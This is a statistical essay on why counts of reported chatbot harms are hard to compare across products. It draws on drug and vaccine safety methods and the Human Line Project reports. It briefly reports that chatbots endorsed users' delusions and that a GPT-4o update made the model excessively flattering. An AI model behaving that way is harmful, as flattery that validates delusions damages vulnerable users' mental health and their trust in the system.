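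The weight-loss drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide are a recent example. The FDA flagged hair loss as a possible side effect in 2023, and *Alopecia Risk With GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists* found a jump in reports of it around that time. But use of both drugs was growing quickly, and tirzepatide only entered the US market in 2022, so reports would have risen even without publicity. The evidence for natalizumab, the multiple sclerosis drug from the first section, is no stronger, because *Proportionate and disproportionate reporting of different infectious complications of disease modifying therapy* infers the effect of publicity rather than measuring it. Measuring it would require counting true cases before and after the publicity. The notoriety effect is very plausible, but these examples don't show how large it is.

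Publicity can also spill over to similar products. *Characterization of Antineoplastic Agents Inducing Taste and Smell Disorders* calls this the ripple effect. If stories about ChatGPT lead families to look through conversations on every chatbot, the stories raise q for its rivals too, and they distort the comparison between products less than the total count.

The Weber effect is a peak in reports one to two years after a drug's launch, followed by a decline. The usual explanation is that doctors watch new drugs closely and then lose interest. Studies of the effect have had mixed results. *Diverging Safety Signals* covers three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, of which only nusinersen had the typical peak at the end of the second year. *Comparison of Hemorrhagic Risk between Prasugrel and Clopidogrel* used US data in which reports of bleeding with the blood thinner prasugrel rose from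 227 in the first two years to 305 in the next two.

Even a clear peak in reports can have a cause other than reporting habits. Japan required the makers of iguratimod, an arthritis drug, to monitor every patient, so reporting habits should have mattered much less. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* still found the most side effects just after launch, and attributes the decline to the company's safety measures. If so, c fell, not q. Changes in usage can also produce a peak, so *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* compared quarterly reports with the amount of each drug shipped.

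Something like the Weber effect may apply to AI as a whole. Trout and colleagues point out that public attention to AI brings in more incident reports, while individual incidents become less newsworthy as the technology becomes routine. They suspect the second effect is much stronger. If they are right, a new kind of chatbot would attract more reports per case than an established one, which would partly offset the extra reports that a famous name attracts.

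The effect of litigation is the easiest to see, because the FDA's database records who filed each report. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* looked for drugs linked to the death of bone tissue using the reporting odds ratio, which compares how common a harm is among one drug's reports with how common it is among all other reports. The ratio for the HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil was 157.9 across all reports but 6.33 in reports from health professionals alone. Lawyers had filed 5,937 of the drug's 7,027 cases. *Gynecological malignancy signal triage* found that cancer reports peaked sharply in 2021, mostly because of the heartburn drug ranitidine, and that lawyers had filed a substantial share of them.

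But the same bone study shows that litigation rarely creates a signal. When the researchers removed every report filed by a lawyer, 46 of 47 drug signals remained. That test is too lenient, because many clients of law firms file reports as consumers. When the researchers kept only health professionals' reports, 35 signals remained. Tenofovir's ratio was still high, at 6.33, so the lawsuits seem to have inflated, by a factor of 25, an association that health professionals also reported.

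### Toyota in 2009 and 2010

In August 2009 a Lexus, made by Toyota, accelerated out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing four people. A floor mat had trapped the accelerator pedal. News programmes played a passenger's emergency call from the car. Toyota recalled about 4 million vehicles over floor mats that autumn and another 2.3 million over sticking pedals in January 2010.

Drivers in the United States can file complaints with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). By mid-February 2010, its files contained allegations that sudden acceleration in Toyotas had killed 34 people since 2000. Complaints filed in the few weeks after the January recall alleged 13 of these deaths, in crashes dating back as far as 2005. The number of alleged deaths rose to 52 by early March and 89 by late May, when NHTSA had received more than 6,200 complaints about sudden acceleration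 in Toyotas.

The count of alleged deaths grew by 55 in a little over three months because drivers and relatives were now reporting old crashes. The deaths were clearly not all recent, since Toyotas would then have gone from killing three or four people a year over the previous decade to about 16 a month. Neither exposure nor the danger of the cars had changed much, but q had risen for the whole decade at once.

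Publicity about real mechanical defects in Toyotas multiplied the complaints, many of which were probably mistaken. NHTSA examined data recorders from 58 crashed Toyotas whose drivers had alleged sudden acceleration, and in 35 of them the driver had not braked at all. These drivers most likely pressed the wrong pedal. NASA engineers looked for an electronic fault and reported in 2011 that they had found none that could explain the complaints, although in 2013 an Oklahoma jury blamed the software for a fatal crash. In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal case over misleading statements about the mechanical defects.

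For chatbots, investigators can make the same check by recording the date of the harm separately from the date of the report. A burst of reports about old cases means q has risen. A burst of reports about recent cases is harder to interpret, because c, q or exposure may have risen.

### Corrections and their limits

Removing duplicates is the easiest correction, and it can change the count a lot. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports* matched 8.7 million reports in the FDA's database to 7.1 million cases, and almost 1 per cent of the reports still looked like repeats. Kumar and colleagues merged 602 candidate records into 487. Removing duplicates turns a count of reports into a count of reported cases, but it can't show how many cases went unreported. It also works best for well-documented cases. When accounts of anonymous users give few details, researchers may fail to match two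 accounts of the same case or may mistake two cases for one.

Delay adjustment estimates how many cases have occurred but not yet surfaced. Analysts use past cases to estimate how long reports take to arrive, then scale up recent counts. If 40 per cent of cases surface within three months, ten known cases from three months ago imply about 25 in total. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days, but their fitted curve implies a median of only about 17, so a few very late reports dominate the average. The method assumes that future delays will resemble past ones. A famous lawsuit can break that assumption by prompting reports of years of old cases at once, as the Toyota recall did. A new chatbot has no past cases from which to estimate the delay.

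Capture-recapture estimates the number of missing cases from the overlap between two lists. Biologists developed it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose that investigators find 40 cases in news archives and 30 in court records, and that 24 are in both. The news covers 24 of the 30 court cases, or 80 per cent. If it covers 80 per cent of all cases, the total is

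> 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The two lists together contain 46 different cases, so the estimate is that four are missing.

This works only if a case on one list is no more likely than any other case to be on the second. Suppose there were 200 cases, and in 150 of them the family had no transcript and no lawyer, so neither journalists nor courts heard of them. The remaining 50 could overlap exactly as above, so the method would still give an estimate of 50, and 154 cases would be missing instead of four. Journalists also find cases through lawsuits, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate further. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor would be a poor pair of lists for the same reason, since Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases' sources overlap substantially.

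Comparing products with this method requires it to miss the same fraction of cases for each one. It probably misses a larger share for a less famous chatbot, because journalists and lawyers are less likely to hear about those cases. A less famous chatbot also has fewer known cases, which makes the estimate unstable. With four cases in the news and three in court, the estimate is 12 if one case is on both lists and six if two are.

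Investigators can also calculate how much the missing cases could matter, instead of trying to fill them in. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends this for incident databases, using bounds that widen as the unreported fraction grows. Suppose that 80 of 100 reported cases involve product A, and that 90 per cent of all cases go unreported. There are then 1,000 cases, and A's share lies between 8 per cent, if none of the unreported cases involve A, and 98 per cent, if all of them do. Both extremes are implausible, but narrowing the range requires evidence about q for each product.

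The last correction adjusts for media attention. For fraud and other incidents involving deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts the monthly number of incidents from Google searches for "deepfake" and the popularity of deepfake software. They treated the variation the model didn't explain as a sign of underlying risk. This remainder jumped in March 2022, while the raw counts didn't surge until 2023.

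Such a model treats attention as something that raises reports, but attention also responds to harm. Suppose a chatbot update triples the number of cases from 10 to 30 a month while q, the share of cases reported, stays at 20 per cent. Reports rise from two to six, and journalists write three times as many articles because there are three times as many cases to write about. The model attributes the rise in reports to the coverage and estimates that risk has not changed. That estimate would be correct if cases had stayed at 10 while a celebrity trial tripled both coverage and q, which would also have raised reports from two to six. The model's input data are the same in both situations.

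To tell whether publicity or new harm caused a rise in reports, investigators need either news coverage prompted by something other than new harm, such as a trial scheduled long in advance, or a count of cases that doesn't depend on publicity, such as hospital admissions. Without either, adjusting each chatbot's reports for its news coverage would tend to make a dangerous product look safer than it is, because real harm would have prompted some of that coverage. In Toyota's case, the adjustment would have removed part of the evidence for the trapped and sticking pedals along with the mistaken complaints.

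## Comparing shares of reports with shares of use

Investigators who cannot correct for missing reports can still check whether a product's share of reports is larger than its share of use. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* has the most suitable public counts. They come from the Human Line Project, a support group for people whose mental health suffered from chatbot use and for their families. The group collected accounts through forms on its website between August 2025 and February 2026.

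People describing harm to themselves submitted 137 accounts, and relatives, partners and friends submitted 100. Researchers, most of them at King's College London, removed duplicates, empty answers and accounts with too little detail. That left 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand reports, which should represent close to 185 separate cases. A pair of clinicians coded each report, and a third settled disagreements.

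The clinicians found clear descriptions of delusional beliefs in 102 of the reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs. Isolation was the most common consequence (105 reports), followed by relationship breakdown (61), hospital admission (39) and job loss (31). Four relatives or friends described a suicide. The researchers could not verify diagnoses, and before the third clinician stepped in, the pairs agreed on whether delusions were present in only 71 per cent of reports.

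The people who wrote these accounts chose to do so, and many had a reason to find this particular group. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes how the group began. Etienne Brisson, whose relative had spent three weeks in hospital after becoming convinced that ChatGPT was sentient, looked for similar stories on Reddit and wrote to about 25 people. Around ten replied, and six of those replies involved a death or a hospital stay. Another founding member, Allan Brooks, told the New York Times about his delusions with ChatGPT. A man in New York State recognised his own experience in the article and joined the group.

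The reports divide between products as follows. The last column gives the range of expected counts that is compatible with each total:

| Product | First-hand | Second-hand | Total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 55 | 71 | 126 | 105–150 |
| Character.AI | 13 | 2 | 15 | 8.4–24.7 |
| Gemini | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3.5–15.8 |
| Claude | 5 | 2 | 7 | 2.8–14.4 |
| Grok | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1.6–11.7 |
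| Copilot | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.2–7.2 |
| Replika | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.03–5.6 |

The counts for the seven products add up to 164, so at least 21 reports name none of them. The number is higher if some people named several products, which the form for relatives and friends allowed. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's majority may simply reflect its market share. If that were the whole explanation, every product would have about the same number of reports per user.

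### Dividing by users

Mengesha and colleagues put ChatGPT at about 850 million weekly users in December 2025 and Character.AI at 45 million monthly users that year. Gemini had more than 650 million monthly users in October, according to Google (2025). Reports per million users are then

> ChatGPT: 126 / 850 = 0.148
> Character.AI: 15 / 45 = 0.333
> Gemini: 8 / 650 = 0.012

Character.AI thus has 2.2 times as many reports per user as ChatGPT, and ChatGPT has 12 times as many as Gemini. (None of the three figures is an annual rate, because people could report harm from any date. Only the comparison between products is of interest.)

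Some of this could be chance. Even if a product's true rate never changes, its number of reports will vary. If reports arrive independently of each other, the Poisson distribution describes the variation: when the expected number is μ, the probability of exactly k reports is

> μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

Investigators know k and want to estimate μ. The lower limit of the exact 95 per cent interval is the μ at which k or more reports would have a probability of 2.5 per cent. The upper limit is the μ at which k or fewer would have that probability. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives limits of 1.6 and 11.7 for Grok's five reports, and 0.2 and 7.2 for Copilot's two. These ranges overlap so much that the order of the two products in the table means very little. Precision improves slowly as the count grows. For 30 reports, a table from McGill University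 gives limits of 20.2 and 42.8, so the upper limit is still more than twice the lower one.

The usual method for comparing two products is the conditional binomial test, which tests how reports are split between them, given their combined total. ChatGPT and Character.AI have 141 reports between them. If both had the same number of reports per user, each report would have a 45 in 895 chance, or 5 per cent, of concerning Character.AI. Character.AI would then have about seven reports on average, and would have 15 or more about one time in 200.

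The same idea gives an interval for the ratio. Character.AI's 15 of 141 reports are compatible with a true share of about 6 to 17 per cent, and

> rate ratio = share / (1 − share) × 850 / 45

converts these limits into ratios of 1.2 and 3.9. For ChatGPT against Gemini, the interval runs from about 6 to 28.

Vaccine researchers use this method to compare the numbers of infections in two groups. *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19* found that it consistently gave wider intervals than four alternatives, especially with few cases, and that all five nearly agreed once there were 60 cases. A common logarithmic shortcut gives intervals of 1.3 to 3.8 for Character.AI and 6 to 25 for Gemini. Although the comparison involves 134 reports, only eight are Gemini's, so its upper limit still depends on the method.

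Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for either ratio. But the intervals are probably too narrow, because one newspaper article can add several reports at once and because the intervals ignore error in the user counts.

### Checking the numbers of users

The ChatGPT figure counts weekly users, while the other two count monthly users. If half of Gemini's monthly users open it in a given week, the ratio of ChatGPT's reports per user to Gemini's falls from 12 to 6. The same correction for Character.AI raises the ratio of its reports per user to ChatGPT's from 2.2 to 4.5.

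Sources also disagree about how many users Character.AI has. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* reports an average of 80 minutes of use a day and the chief executive's figure of 20 million monthly users. With 20 million users instead of 45 million, Character.AI would have about 5 times as many reports per user as ChatGPT, with an interval of roughly 3 to 9.

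ChatGPT's figure is less of a problem. Michigan Public cites 800 million weekly users, and OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* gave more than 900 million in February 2026. Using either would change the ratios by only about 6 per cent. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate of 810 million monthly users for late 2025, which is hard to reconcile with 800 million weekly users. Even that figure puts ChatGPT at 13 times Gemini.

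The date matters more. Only 86 reports include the date the harm began, and most of those dates fall between April and September 2025, when all these products except perhaps Character.AI had far fewer users. Gemini had 450 million monthly users in July, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT holds two thirds market share as Gemini and Grok gain ground*. Linear interpolation between the January and December figures from Mengesha and colleagues gives 600 million for ChatGPT. With these figures, ChatGPT still has 12 times as many reports per user as Gemini, because both grew at a similar pace. The ratio of Character.AI's reports per user to ChatGPT's falls to 1.6, with an interval of 0.9 to 2.7, so chance could now explain the whole difference.

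The cases may also cluster in time because ChatGPT changed. The researchers note that in April 2025 ChatGPT began to remember earlier conversations, and OpenAI admitted that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. If those changes caused many of the cases, a single ratio for ChatGPT averages a worse version with better ones. The researchers acknowledge that growth in use could also explain the cluster.

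The comparison changes when use is measured by web visits. ChatGPT had 68 per cent of visits to AI websites on 25 December 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's market share falls to 68 percent as Gemini closes in*, and 68 per cent of the reports name ChatGPT. The match is partly luck, so it does not show that market share fully explains the share of reports. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) puts ChatGPT's share of visits at about 76 per cent in June 2025, nearer the time of most of the harm, and at 53 per cent in May 2026.

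Even when the leading product's share of reports matches its share of use, the two shares can differ greatly for other products. In December, Gemini had 18 per cent of visits but only 4 per cent of the reports.

Since 69 per cent of the reports came from North America, a survey of Americans is arguably a better guide to exposure than worldwide figures. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) asked US adults in February 2026 which chatbots they ever use. In this table, the last two columns divide each product's reports by the survey figure or by its December share of visits, and set ChatGPT's result to 1:

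| Product | US adults who ever use it | Share of web visits | Reports per user | Reports per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 68% | 1 | 1 |
| Character.AI | 3% | – | 1.7 | – |
| Gemini | 24% | 18.2% | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Claude | 6% | about 2% | 0.41 | 1.9 |
| Grok | 8% | 2.9% | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Copilot | 17% | 1.2% | 0.04 | 0.90 |

Claude has fewer than half as many reports per user as ChatGPT, but nearly twice as many per visit. Copilot looks 25 times safer than ChatGPT by one measure and about equally safe by the other, though it has only two reports. The per-user rates rely on a survey that counts a person who tried Copilot once as a user and leaves out teenagers, who make up a large part of Character.AI's audience. The per-visit rates rely on web figures, which omit apps.

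Relative to use, ChatGPT has more reports than Gemini on all these measures, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. Using web shares from June 2025, when Gemini had just under 9 per cent of visits, lowers the ratio from 12 to about 1.9, and the interval includes 1.

### Who fills in the form

Even with perfect user figures, the ratio of two products' reports per user equals the ratio of their harm rates only if the reporting probability, q, is the same for both.

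The reports contain direct evidence that it is not. Character.AI has 4.5 times as many first-hand reports per user as ChatGPT, but only half as many second-hand reports per user. Such a difference would rarely arise by chance. The two kinds of report are much closer for Gemini: ChatGPT's rate is 14 times Gemini's in first-hand reports and 11 times in second-hand ones.

One explanation is that parents know little about what their children do on Character.AI. Of the 13 reports about minors, 12 came from the minors themselves. Another explanation is that relatives and users report different harms. Relatives described a loss of insight in 60 per cent of their reports, compared with 22 per cent of first-hand reports, and someone in the middle of a delusion is unlikely to report it. Reports about a chatbot that mostly causes delusions would then come mainly from relatives, and reports about one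 that mostly causes compulsive use would come mainly from its users.

In either case, the combined ratio of 2.2 depends on how many people of each kind the group happened to reach. The ratio would have been 1.6 if there had been twice as many second-hand reports, divided between products in the same proportions.

The form may also have steered people toward the products it named. The version for relatives and friends listed ChatGPT, Replika, Character.AI and JanitorAI, while anyone reporting Gemini, Claude, Grok or Copilot had to tick "Other" and type the name. Somebody whose relative used both ChatGPT and Gemini could easily have ticked only ChatGPT. But being listed did not guarantee reports, since relatives and friends submitted none about Replika.

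For reporting alone to explain the 12-fold gap between ChatGPT and Gemini, a case on ChatGPT would have to be 12 times as likely to reach the group. That seems like a lot, though less so for a group that grew out of ChatGPT cases and became known through a newspaper story about one. If half of Gemini's monthly users are active weekly, a sixfold difference would be enough. The group also hears from very few of the people who might have something to report. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, which Michigan Public converts to some 560,000 people. That is more than 4,000 people for every ChatGPT report, though many of them would be ill without a chatbot. When so few people report, one well-placed article or online forum can multiply a product's reports.

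Character.AI's users are also younger and may be more vulnerable to begin with. The two ratios are therefore best read as reasons to look more closely at Character.AI and to find out why Gemini has so few reports.

### Products with few reports or none

A small app may have no reports at all. If its expected number of reports is μ, the probability of seeing none is e^(−μ), which drops to 5 per cent when μ is 3. Zero reports from n users are therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 3/n. Drug researchers call this the rule of three. (McMaster's upper limit for a count of zero is 3.7 because it leaves 2.5 per cent in the tail instead of 5.)

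ChatGPT has 0.148 reports per million users, so an app would need about 20 million users before having no reports would be evidence of a lower rate than ChatGPT's. An app with 2 million users and three times ChatGPT's rate would still have a 41 per cent chance of no reports, since the expected number would be 0.9.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions about any claim that researchers saw no harm: how thoroughly they looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. In a clinical trial, doctors examine everyone, so 3/n is an upper limit on the rate of harm, whereas for a website form it is an upper limit only on the rate of reports. If 1 per cent of cases lead to a report, the upper limit on the rate of harm is 100 times higher.

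According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance advises companies not to calculate the frequency of a side effect from voluntary reports. If a side effect appears only after a drug goes on sale, the guidance advises them to apply the rule of three to the patients in their trials instead. The resulting official frequency can be higher than the true one, even though nobody saw the side effect in a trial.

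Comparisons also need more cases than most people expect. If two products have equal exposure and one has double the other's rate, two thirds of the cases should involve the worse product, compared with half if the rates were equal. Investigators need about 70 cases across both products to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They need roughly 200 if the worse product has only 5 per cent of the combined use.

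The 141 reports on ChatGPT and Character.AI fall short of that. If Character.AI's true ratio were 2, a sample of this size would give a significant result only about half the time. The result is significant only if at least 14 of the reports are about Character.AI, which corresponds to an estimated ratio of 2.1. Any significant excess in a sample this small will therefore be estimated as at least a doubling, even when the true ratio is smaller.

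Small products tend to come out at both ends of a ranking, because a single report can move them a long way. At ChatGPT's rate, an app with 300,000 users would expect 0.044 reports. If it gets one, it appears to be 22 times as dangerous as ChatGPT. Shrinkage pulls such estimates towards the average, and pulls hardest where there is least evidence. A simple version adds half a report to both the observed and the expected number:

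> (1 + 0.5) / (0.044 + 0.5) = 2.8

The same step hardly affects Character.AI. At ChatGPT's rate it would have 6.7 reports, and it has 15, so its ratio falls from 15 / 6.7 to 15.5 / 7.2, both about 2.2. The drawback is that a dangerous small app will look nearly average until it has harmed several people. A regulator could rank apps by the shrunken figure and still investigate the single case.

Investigators usually test the data repeatedly as reports come in, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If two products are equally dangerous, one test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14 per cent with five tests of the accumulating data and about 25 per cent with 20. To keep the overall chance at 5 per cent over five equally spaced tests, each test needs a stricter threshold of about 1.6 per cent, which raises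 the number of cases required from 70 to about 85.

Testing many products also makes false alarms more likely. In 20 independent comparisons between equally safe products, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. Trying several denominators and publishing the most striking result has a similar effect, but investigators can avoid this by fixing the unit, the date and the source of the user figures before they see the counts.

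### Disproportionality analysis

Drug regulators often have no good exposure figures, so they compare reports with other reports. A disproportionality analysis tests whether one kind of harm makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. Suppose that a database of chatbot complaints contains these invented numbers:

| | Reports of delusions | Reports of other harms |
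|---|---|---|
| Companion app | 12 | 28 |
| All other chatbots | 60 | 300 |

The reporting odds ratio divides the odds in the first row by the odds in the second:

> (12 / 28) / (60 / 300) = 2.1

Its 95 per cent interval runs from 1.03 to 4.5. Many analysts call a result a signal if the lower limit is above 1, so this one just qualifies.

The information component compares the observed number of reports with the number expected if product and harm were unrelated. Delusions make up 72 of all 400 reports and the app has 40 reports, so the expected number is 40 × 72 / 400 = 7.2. The formula includes the shrinkage described above:

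> log₂((12 + 0.5) / (7.2 + 0.5)) = 0.70

An information component of zero means no association, and each additional unit means a doubling. Here the interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.4, which includes zero, so this method gives no signal where the odds ratio gave a weak one. With only 12 reports, whether a signal appears can depend on the method.

Neither calculation uses the number of users. The app's delusion reports equal its exposure × its rate of delusions × the reporting probability, and its other reports equal the same exposure × its rate of other harms × the reporting probability. Dividing one by the other cancels the exposure and any effect of fame that raises reports of all harms by the same proportion, which makes the method attractive for comparing a well-known chatbot with an obscure one.

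Comparing reports of different harms from the same product does not correct for publicity that raises reports of only one of them. For example, the phrase "ChatGPT psychosis" probably makes people more likely to report delusions involving ChatGPT without making them more likely to report bad financial advice from it.

Because the odds ratio leaves out exposure, it does not measure how often harm occurs. If the companion app tripled its users' risk of every harm, it would have 36 reports of delusions and 84 of other harms, and the odds ratio would still be 2.1. If its makers halved the other harms and left delusions unchanged, the app would become safer, but its odds ratio would double to 4.3. A ratio of 2.1 therefore means that delusions are overrepresented among complaints about the app, not that its users have 2.1 times the risk of delusions. The overrepresentation may still be a good reason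 to read the complaints.

The method also needs a database that covers many kinds of harm. The Human Line Project asks only about mental health, so its reports could at most show whether, for example, delusions are more common relative to isolation on one chatbot than on another. Even that test requires knowing how often each harm was reported for each product, and the published results give harms and products only separately.

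### How a dominant product hides signals

The comparison group in a disproportionality analysis consists of other products' reports. If one product supplies most of these, it largely determines what looks normal. Analysts call the resulting loss of signals masking. Suppose that half of the market leader's reports concern delusions:

| | Reports of delusions | Reports of other harms |
|---|---|---|
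| Market leader | 400 | 400 |
| Companion app | 15 | 35 |
| All other chatbots | 15 | 135 |

Delusions make up 30 per cent of the companion app's reports and 10 per cent of those on the smaller chatbots. Compared with the smaller chatbots alone, the app has a reporting odds ratio of 3.9 for delusions. Adding the leader to the comparison group lowers the ratio to 0.55, which makes the app appear to have disproportionately few delusion reports.

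The leader's large share of reports can also mask its own signals. In this example the leader has 80 per cent of all reports, so it is expected to have 80 per cent of the reports of any harm. Even if every report of a harm concerned the leader, the observed number would be only 1.25 times the expected number. For delusions the ratio is 1.16, although the leader's reporting odds ratio is 5.7. With a tenth as many reports in every cell, the odds ratio would still give a signal but the information component would not. ChatGPT has 68 per cent of the Human Line Project reports, which would similarly limit its ratio of observed to expected reports to about 1.5.

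The odds ratio avoids this ceiling because it leaves the leader out of its own comparison group, but many new reports about one harm can still hide another. Suppose that 40 of the leader's 400 reports concern emotional dependence, compared with 5 per cent of reports on other products. The leader's odds ratio for dependence is 2.1. Publicity then brings in 400 new reports of delusions for the leader. The same 40 dependence reports now make up 5 per cent of its 800 reports, so the odds ratio falls to 1.

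Analysts can check for masking by repeating the calculation without the leader's reports, or without reports of the harm that is in the news. In the table above, removing the leader reveals the companion app's signal but reduces the comparison group from 950 reports to 150. Removing the 126 reports that name ChatGPT from the Human Line Project's database would leave only 59 for all other products combined.

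## How many cases would occur without the product

To tell whether a product causes harm, investigators need the background rate, b. Comparing products with each other cannot show this, because they could all be equally harmful or equally harmless. Multiplying b by exposure gives the number of cases to expect without the product. An observed-to-expected analysis divides the number of known cases by this number, and a ratio well above 1 suggests that the product causes some of them.

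Vaccine researchers rely on this method because a vaccination campaign reaches millions of people in a few months, and some of them will fall ill soon afterwards for unrelated reasons. In *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2013) calculated that within six weeks of a vaccination, about eight in every 10 million people would by coincidence develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that causes weakness and sometimes paralysis.

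*The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool* (Serradell, Fretta and colleagues, 2025) lists three inputs for the expected number of cases: exposure, the background rate, and the risk window, which is the period after vaccination when the harm is likely to appear.

### Guillain-Barré syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination

Abara, Gee and colleagues (2023), in *Reports of Guillain-Barré Syndrome After COVID-19 Vaccination in the United States*, used all three. They found 912 possible cases in the US database of voluntary vaccine reports, checked the medical records they could get, and confirmed 295. The background rate in US adults was 1.51 per 100,000 person-years. For Janssen's vaccine and a risk window of 21 days, the expected number is therefore

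> 17.9 million doses × 21/365.25 years × 1.51/100,000 = 15.6

| Vaccine | Doses | Cases within 21 days | Expected cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | 267 million | 77 | 232 | 0.33 |
| Moderna | 203 million | 72 | 176 | 0.41 |
| Janssen | 18 million | 59 | 15.6 | 3.8 |

Pfizer's vaccine was the most used and had the most cases, but only a third of the number expected by coincidence. Janssen's had the fewest cases, but almost four times the expected number, with an interval of 2.9 to 4.9. Ranking the vaccines by number of reports would have put them in exactly the wrong order. *Rare cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination, Germany* found the same pattern, with 50 cases and an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.34 for Pfizer's vaccine, and 23 cases and a ratio of 4.2 for Janssen's.

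Many Guillain-Barré cases after Pfizer's vaccine probably never reached the database or lacked the records to confirm them, since the vaccine is unlikely to prevent two thirds of cases. If the same fraction of Janssen cases was missing, Janssen's true ratio would be about 11. This estimate could be too high, because early publicity about Janssen's cases may have made doctors more likely to report new ones.

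The ratio also depends on the risk window. Extending it to 42 days doubled the expected number of cases for the Janssen vaccine to 31.2 but added only 14 observed cases, so the ratio fell to 2.3. A window that is too long makes a real effect look smaller. The background rate is more than twice as high in people over 65 as in people under 50, so a vaccine given mostly to older people would look dangerous if analysts used the rate for young adults.

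When the expected number of cases is very small, a few cases can be enough to link a harm to a product. *RSV Vaccination Programme for Older Adults* (Cullen, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) followed people aged 75 to 79 in Scotland who received an RSV vaccine. Within 28 days, nine of them were admitted to hospital with Guillain-Barré syndrome, compared with 0.74 expected from the background rate. At that rate, nine or more cases would occur by chance about once in 10 million times, so the result is convincing even though the researchers tested 39 conditions.

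The method works better for checking a suspicion than for finding new problems. Serradell and colleagues, most of whom work for vaccine makers, report that companies' analyses of this kind found no new safety concerns during the pandemic. Constant news coverage encouraged people to report illnesses, which inflated the observed counts. The background rates were also uncertain. *Characterizing the incidence of adverse events of special interest for COVID-19 vaccines*, a study of 127 million people in eight countries, found that rates varied greatly between databases.

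Background rates were hardest to estimate for newly described illnesses, because nobody knew how common they had been before. For one such syndrome, a regulator asked a company to count similar conditions, including sepsis, which is hundreds of times more common, and the results were impossible to interpret.

"AI psychosis" has a similar problem because nobody can have it without a chatbot. Its background rate is zero by definition, so a single case would make the ratio infinite. Investigators who want to know whether chatbots cause psychosis have to count first psychotic episodes of every kind among users.

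### Expected cases among 800 million users

A chatbot with 800 million weekly users throughout a year has about 800 million user-years of exposure. WHO's *Suicide worldwide in 2021* estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide that year. According to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), that corresponds to 8.9 per 100,000 people after adjustment for age. For psychosis, Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined studies from many countries and estimated 26.6 first episodes per 100,000 person-years. With the suicide rate rounded to 9, the expected numbers are

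> 800 million × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 suicides a year
> 800 million × 26.6 / 100,000 = 213,000 first psychotic episodes a year

That is about 200 deaths and 580 first episodes a day if the chatbot has no effect. With the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI announced in autumn 2026, the annual figures would be 108,000 deaths and 319,000 first episodes.

Both numbers depend on who the users are. UN News (2025) gives suicide rates from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean region to 11.5 in Africa, which would put the expected number of suicides between 32,000 and 92,000. The US rate is about 14, so the 18 per cent of ChatGPT's users who live there would account for about 20,000 deaths.

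Adjusting for age makes less difference. WHO estimates that 56 per cent of suicides occur before the age of 50. Few of these deaths are among children, and about 4 billion people are between 15 and 49, so the rate in that group is around 10 per 100,000. If all 800 million users were in that age group, the expected number of suicides would rise from 72,000 to about 80,000.

The psychosis figure is less certain. The 95 per cent interval around 26.6 runs from 22.0 to 31.7, or from 176,000 to 254,000 episodes, but rates differ between places by more than that. The studies that Jongsma and colleagues reviewed covered only people aged 18 to 64, and nearly four fifths came from Europe. Studies based on whole-population registers found 2.5 times as much schizophrenia as studies that counted patients when they first contacted a service. Men had 1.44 times the rate of women, so if two thirds of users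 were men, the expected number would be 6 per cent higher.

A better calculation would multiply the number of users in each country, age group and sex by the rate for that group. Companies don't publish user numbers in that detail. Even if they did, the rates might not apply to chatbot users, who may be lonelier or healthier than other people of the same age and sex in the same country.

### What a few dozen known cases show

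Hudon's review of news coverage found 36 cases of psychiatric crisis linked to chatbots. Even if all 36 had been suicides among one chatbot's users in a single year, the ratio of observed to expected suicides would be 36 / 72,000, or 0.0005. Taken literally, that ratio would mean the chatbot prevented 99.95 per cent of the suicides expected among its users.

The ratio is absurd because the two numbers count different things. The 72,000 includes every user who dies by suicide, while the 36 includes only people whose deaths a journalist connected with a chatbot. The vaccine database missed perhaps two thirds of cases. For chatbots, the missing fraction is unknown and could be well over 99 per cent, so a small number of known cases is not evidence of safety.

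Finding 36 suicides linked to a chatbot doesn't show whether it is dangerous or safe. If 72,000 of its users would die by suicide each year without it, many of them will have used it in their last days, and some will have told it about their despair. Families and journalists who look for such conversations will find them even if the chatbot made no difference. If it raised or lowered its users' suicide rate by 5 per cent, 3,600 more or fewer of them would die each year, but journalists could easily find the same 36 cases either way.

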